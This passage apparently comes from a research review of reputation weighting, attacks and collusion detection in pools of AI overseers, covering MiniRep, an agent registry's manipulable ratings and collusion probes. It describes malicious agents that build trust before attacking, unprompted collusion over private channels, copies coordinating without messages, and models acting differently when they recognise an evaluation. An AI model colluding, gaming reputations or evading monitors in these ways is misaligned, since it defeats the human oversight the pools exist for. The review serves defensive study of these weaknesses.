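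- The last factor depends on the gap between the two reputations before the duel. $z_i$ is that gap divided by $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$, $z_j$ is the same number with the opposite sign, and $\Phi$ converts each into an estimated chance of winning.

Suppose model A leads model B by 1.41 points, both have a $\sigma$ of 1, and $K$ is 10. The formula gives A an 84% chance of winning. Whichever model wins by 8 marks to 6 gains 0.52 points. If the two had started level, the winner would have gained less than 0.01 points.

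Jiang and colleagues describe the last factor as a larger reward for beating a stronger opponent, but the formula gives a strong model the same reward for beating a weaker one. In Elo, the chess rating system on which the rule is modelled, a favourite with an 84% chance of winning gains only 16% of the maximum for a win, so leaders rise more slowly. Without this reduction, a leader can keep gaining from easy wins, although both papers often match models with similar reputations, which limits the effect.

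The more basic problem is that judging never changes a judge's reputation. Only the two duelling models gain or lose reputation, so a model that writes excellent answers but judges carelessly keeps its full weight. This removes the usual reward for strategically agreeing with other judges, but a judge could still raise its share of the weight by marking down strong rivals. Hahn and colleagues warn that someone who controls one model could inflate its reputation, skew the judging and slip harmful examples into the other models' training data.

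It is also unclear how much the weights help. Hahn and colleagues credit them with part of the pool's improvement, but the experiments they detail vary the choice of instructions and opponents and the size of the pool, not the judges' weights. Their best method beat that of Jiang and colleagues by 2.1% to 7.4% on average, but both methods weight judges in the same way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Reputation also depended on the task. In one pool, different models ranked highest on tests of truthfulness and programming, so a score earned on one kind of work may be a poor guide to performance on another.

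### Letting the current answer override the record

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, studied groups of ten agents that answer the same question, three of them malicious. The agents propose answers rather than judge someone else's, but the system has the same task as an oversight pool, which is to decide how much each one counts. MiniRep handles each question in five steps:

1. It scores each answer by how well it agrees with the others and by whether a small AI model, the verifier, thinks it is correct.
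2. It raises the weight of agents whose answers score above the median and cuts the weight of agents whose answers look suspicious, however good their records are.
3. It caps the combined weight of each clone group, meaning agents that run on the same underlying model.
4. It selects seven agents and combines their answers by weight.
5. It updates the agents' reputations using the scores from step 1.

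This loop uses no audited answers. The researchers trained the verifier to recognise correct answers, but it has only 1.5 billion parameters and can be wrong. MiniRep therefore combines consensus scoring with a fallible audit that takes little compute.

The cap in step 3 limits a group of $m$ copies to the weight of its heaviest member multiplied by:

$$1+0.15(\sqrt m-1)$$

Three equal copies count as 1.11 votes, ten as 1.32 and a hundred as 2.35. The earlier formula for overlapping votes gives 1.11 for three copies if their errors have a correlation of about 0.85. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed cap and did not estimate it from the models' errors.

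They tested the system on 100 tasks each from emotion labelling, competition mathematics and Python programming. The seven attacks included coordinated wrong answers, small errors planted in otherwise honest answers, and agents that behaved well for 30 tasks before attacking. Combining the seven attacks with four mixes of strong and weak models and four choices of malicious agents gave 112 conditions per set of tasks.

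The table compares MiniRep with one vote each and with the kind of Beta reputation that Ye and Steinhardt used. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | One vote each, no attack | Beta, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | One vote each, attacked | Beta, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, exact match | 18.50 | 21.50 | 21.75 | 10.71 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 35.89 | 34.42 | 27.89 | 34.87 | 33.94 |
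| Mathematics | 59.25 | 55.25 | 66.75 | 43.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 76.75 | 77.75 | 51.75 | 73.87 | 78.15 |

Without an attack, giving each agent one vote worked better than all the older reputation systems on three of the four measures. Under attack, it lost about 15 points in mathematics and 28 in programming, while Beta lost about 1 and 3. In these tests, the older systems were mainly useful as protection against dishonest agents, and that protection varied by system and task. EigenTrust, another reputation system, lost 14 points in mathematics but none in programming, where its score under attack (77.92%) almost matched MiniRep's.

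MiniRep did best in mathematics, where it beat all seven alternatives in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. When all the agents ran on weaker models, its average was slightly below Beta's. Its lead over Beta in mathematics was larger without an attack (11.5 points) than with one (7.6), so much of the advantage seems to come from picking better answers in general.

The verifier may explain a large part of this. MiniRep used the verifier's opinion before each decision, while the other reputation systems received it only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't isolate the verifier's contribution. MiniRep was also poor at identifying malicious answers. In programming, it flagged only about 10% of them, yet its accuracy hardly suffered. All the methods favoured programs that passed the examples supplied with the task, a check that is easy to run and partly independent.

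The study also tested agents that built up trust and then turned malicious after 30 tasks. In programming, with seven strong and three weak models, MiniRep scored 81% or 82% against these agents. The best alternative scored between 78% and 81%, and giving each agent one vote scored between 45% and 48%. But the malicious agents attacked on every later task, so the system had many more chances to cut their weight than it would with an overseer that lies only once.

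### Different models, same mistakes

MiniRep's cap applies only to copies of the same model, but different models can make the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine language models together were worth only about two independent votes. If each came from a different clone group, MiniRep would cap none of them. It also treats agreement between different models as evidence of quality, so a shared mistake could raise the reputation of every model that made it, unless the verifier detected it.

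Models may also change their answers to match their peers. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which agents conformed to a wrong majority or to dishonest peers. If models have this tendency even when agreement earns them nothing, better scoring rules won't remove it. The MiniRep tests avoided the problem because the agents answered separately, without debate. An oversight pool can do the same by collecting every verdict before any overseer sees another's.

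### Public reputations for agents

MiniRep requires information about which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a registry of agents could provide it, and cite ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and customer feedback on public blockchains.

The existing records are a weak basis for this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 until 13 May. Owners had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3% to 15% of the entries, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file listing at least one service.

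The feedback is even less reliable. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average. On a scale from 0 to 100, an agent with $n$ ratings averaging $m$ can reach a target average $\tau$ with this many perfect ratings, rounded up:

$$\frac{n(\tau-m)}{100-\tau}$$

For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two perfect ratings to reach 90. The median agent needed one, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. A rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

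The registry doesn't enforce a scale, so one extreme rating can shift an agent's average even more. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

An agent's owner can't rate it directly but can do so from a new account. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated because their accounts had received their first funds from the same source as other reviewers' accounts. Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels. Without the flagged reviewers, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no ratings left.

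Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. A median would limit the effect of a single extreme rating, but it fails if most ratings are fake, and flagged accounts supplied more than 90% of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base. If a pool used such scores to set new overseers' starting weights, people could buy influence for a few cents.

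*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious system called Cairn, where AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another. A rating loses half its influence every three days. Scores stay close to neutral until there is enough evidence, so one rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only from 0.50 to 0.46.

In simulations, Cairn worked well while most raters were honest. When close to half of the raters gave every peer a zero, it wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. Cairn's formula doesn't use a rater's own record, and weighting ratings by that record wouldn't necessarily help, as the simulated attack on the Community Notes filter showed.

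The simulations also show why a pool needs to keep testing overseers it doesn't trust. Chard and colleagues compared how well Cairn identified liars, meaning agents that always gave wrong answers, under different ways of assigning work. Their measure, F1, combines the share of liars found with the share of flagged agents that were liars, and a perfect score is 1. Random assignment scored 1.00, and assignment in proportion to reputation scored 0.94. When agents sent work only to peers above a reputation threshold, the score fell to 0.07, because suspected liars received too little work for anyone to confirm the suspicion.

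### How well do collusion detectors work?

AI agents may coordinate without being told to. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a larger group a private channel while the group worked on a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs. Most of the 19 models showed some unprompted collusion, but "collusion" here includes mild behaviour, such as an agent privately suggesting that the pair avoid duplicating each other's work. Agents also often planned to collude and then didn't follow through, so their messages alone don't reliably predict what they will do.

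*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested detectors on simulated committees of three to eight agents. The agents discussed a case for four rounds, then voted between two options. In some committees, a hidden group had instructions to push the option the evidence didn't support.

A detection rule that used only the votes scored 0.990 after the vote, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same rule detected nothing before the vote, when there was still time to prevent the wrong decision.

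Mohsin and Rahman also measured how many attempts detectors caught before the vote while raising false alarms in at most 1% of innocent committees. The best detector based on the agents' public positions caught 5%, partly because no colluder argued openly for the target option in 57% of attempts. A probe (a small classifier run on a model's internal activity) caught 45% when the researchers trained it on agents' own choices to join or refuse.

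Some probes appeared to do much better because they recognised the instruction to collude. One published probe couldn't distinguish colluders from agents that had received the same instruction and refused it. A live alarm caught 93% of attempts, but mostly by detecting which agents had received the instruction. In a separate test, the researchers trained the goal into the models instead of giving an instruction, and probes identified the colluding agents with a score of 0.995. This suggests probes can detect more than the wording of a prompt. But they need access to a model's internal activity, which organisations that rent models over the internet usually don't have.

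Even a detector that catches 45% of attempts would produce mostly false alarms if collusion were rare. If one decision in 1,000 involved collusion, the pool would get about ten false alarms per 1,000 decisions and would miss the real case more than half the time. The pool could still use the alarms to choose what to audit. Auditing every alarm would mean checking about 1% of decisions and would cover 45% of collusion attempts, whereas random audits at the same rate would cover only 1%.

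### What becomes harder

None of these studies compares AI overseers with human ones, so the differences that follow are inferences.

One AI model can easily be copied to run as a thousand overseers, whereas someone who wants three votes in a human pool has to recruit two colleagues or invent two identities. Copies can also dominate a pool without anyone intending it, for example if an organisation adds ten reviewers and doesn't realise that seven run on the same model.

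Copies of a model can also coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict that the others will answer as it would, so there may be no private channel for a monitor to find. Under consensus scoring, if the copies hold most of the weight, each copy's own judgement is also its best guess of the final verdict, so it has no reason to misreport. But like any leader with a majority, the copies gain influence even when they are wrong, because their shared answer becomes the verdict they are scored against.

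When a developer replaces a model with a new version, the new version may inherit a reputation it hasn't earned. Suppose an overseer has judged 190 of 200 audited items correctly, and its replacement is right only 80% of the time. After 50 more audits, the combined accuracy would still be 92%. Starting from zero would waste useful evidence if the versions are similar. As a compromise, the pool could count the old record as only 20 items, 19 of them correct. After the same 50 audits, the measured accuracy would be 84%.

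An update can also affect many overseers at once. If four of the ten code reviewers run on the same model, all four may get worse on the same day, whereas human reviewers rarely decline together.

### What becomes easier

A pool can test a new version of a model on old items before giving it any weight. If the model is right 80% of the time, 200 stored items with audited answers are enough to measure its accuracy with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. Collecting 200 audited judgements on new items instead would take about 4,000 decisions if the pool audits 5% of changes. Running every overseer on the same stored items also shows which overseers make the same mistakes. The items have to stay private, since a developer might otherwise include them in a model's training data. Old items also can't show how a model handles new kinds of flaw.

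AI overseers also make controlled experiments possible. A pool's operator can give the same code change to two fresh copies of a model, tell only one of them that its colleagues approved the change, and compare the verdicts. Repeating this over many changes would measure conformity directly. The operator could test for strategic agreement the same way, by varying whether the model believes its reputation is at stake. Researchers studying Community Notes could not run such a test. However, Nakamura and colleagues note that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and a dishonest overseer would have a reason to.

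A company that runs its own overseers also knows which model and version each one uses. It can count copies of a model as a single bloc and keep an old version in place until the new one has passed its tests. An open platform may have to rely on what the agents' owners declare. Even accurate names and versions don't show whether two different models learned from the same data or from each other's output, so the operator still needs to compare their mistakes on audited items.
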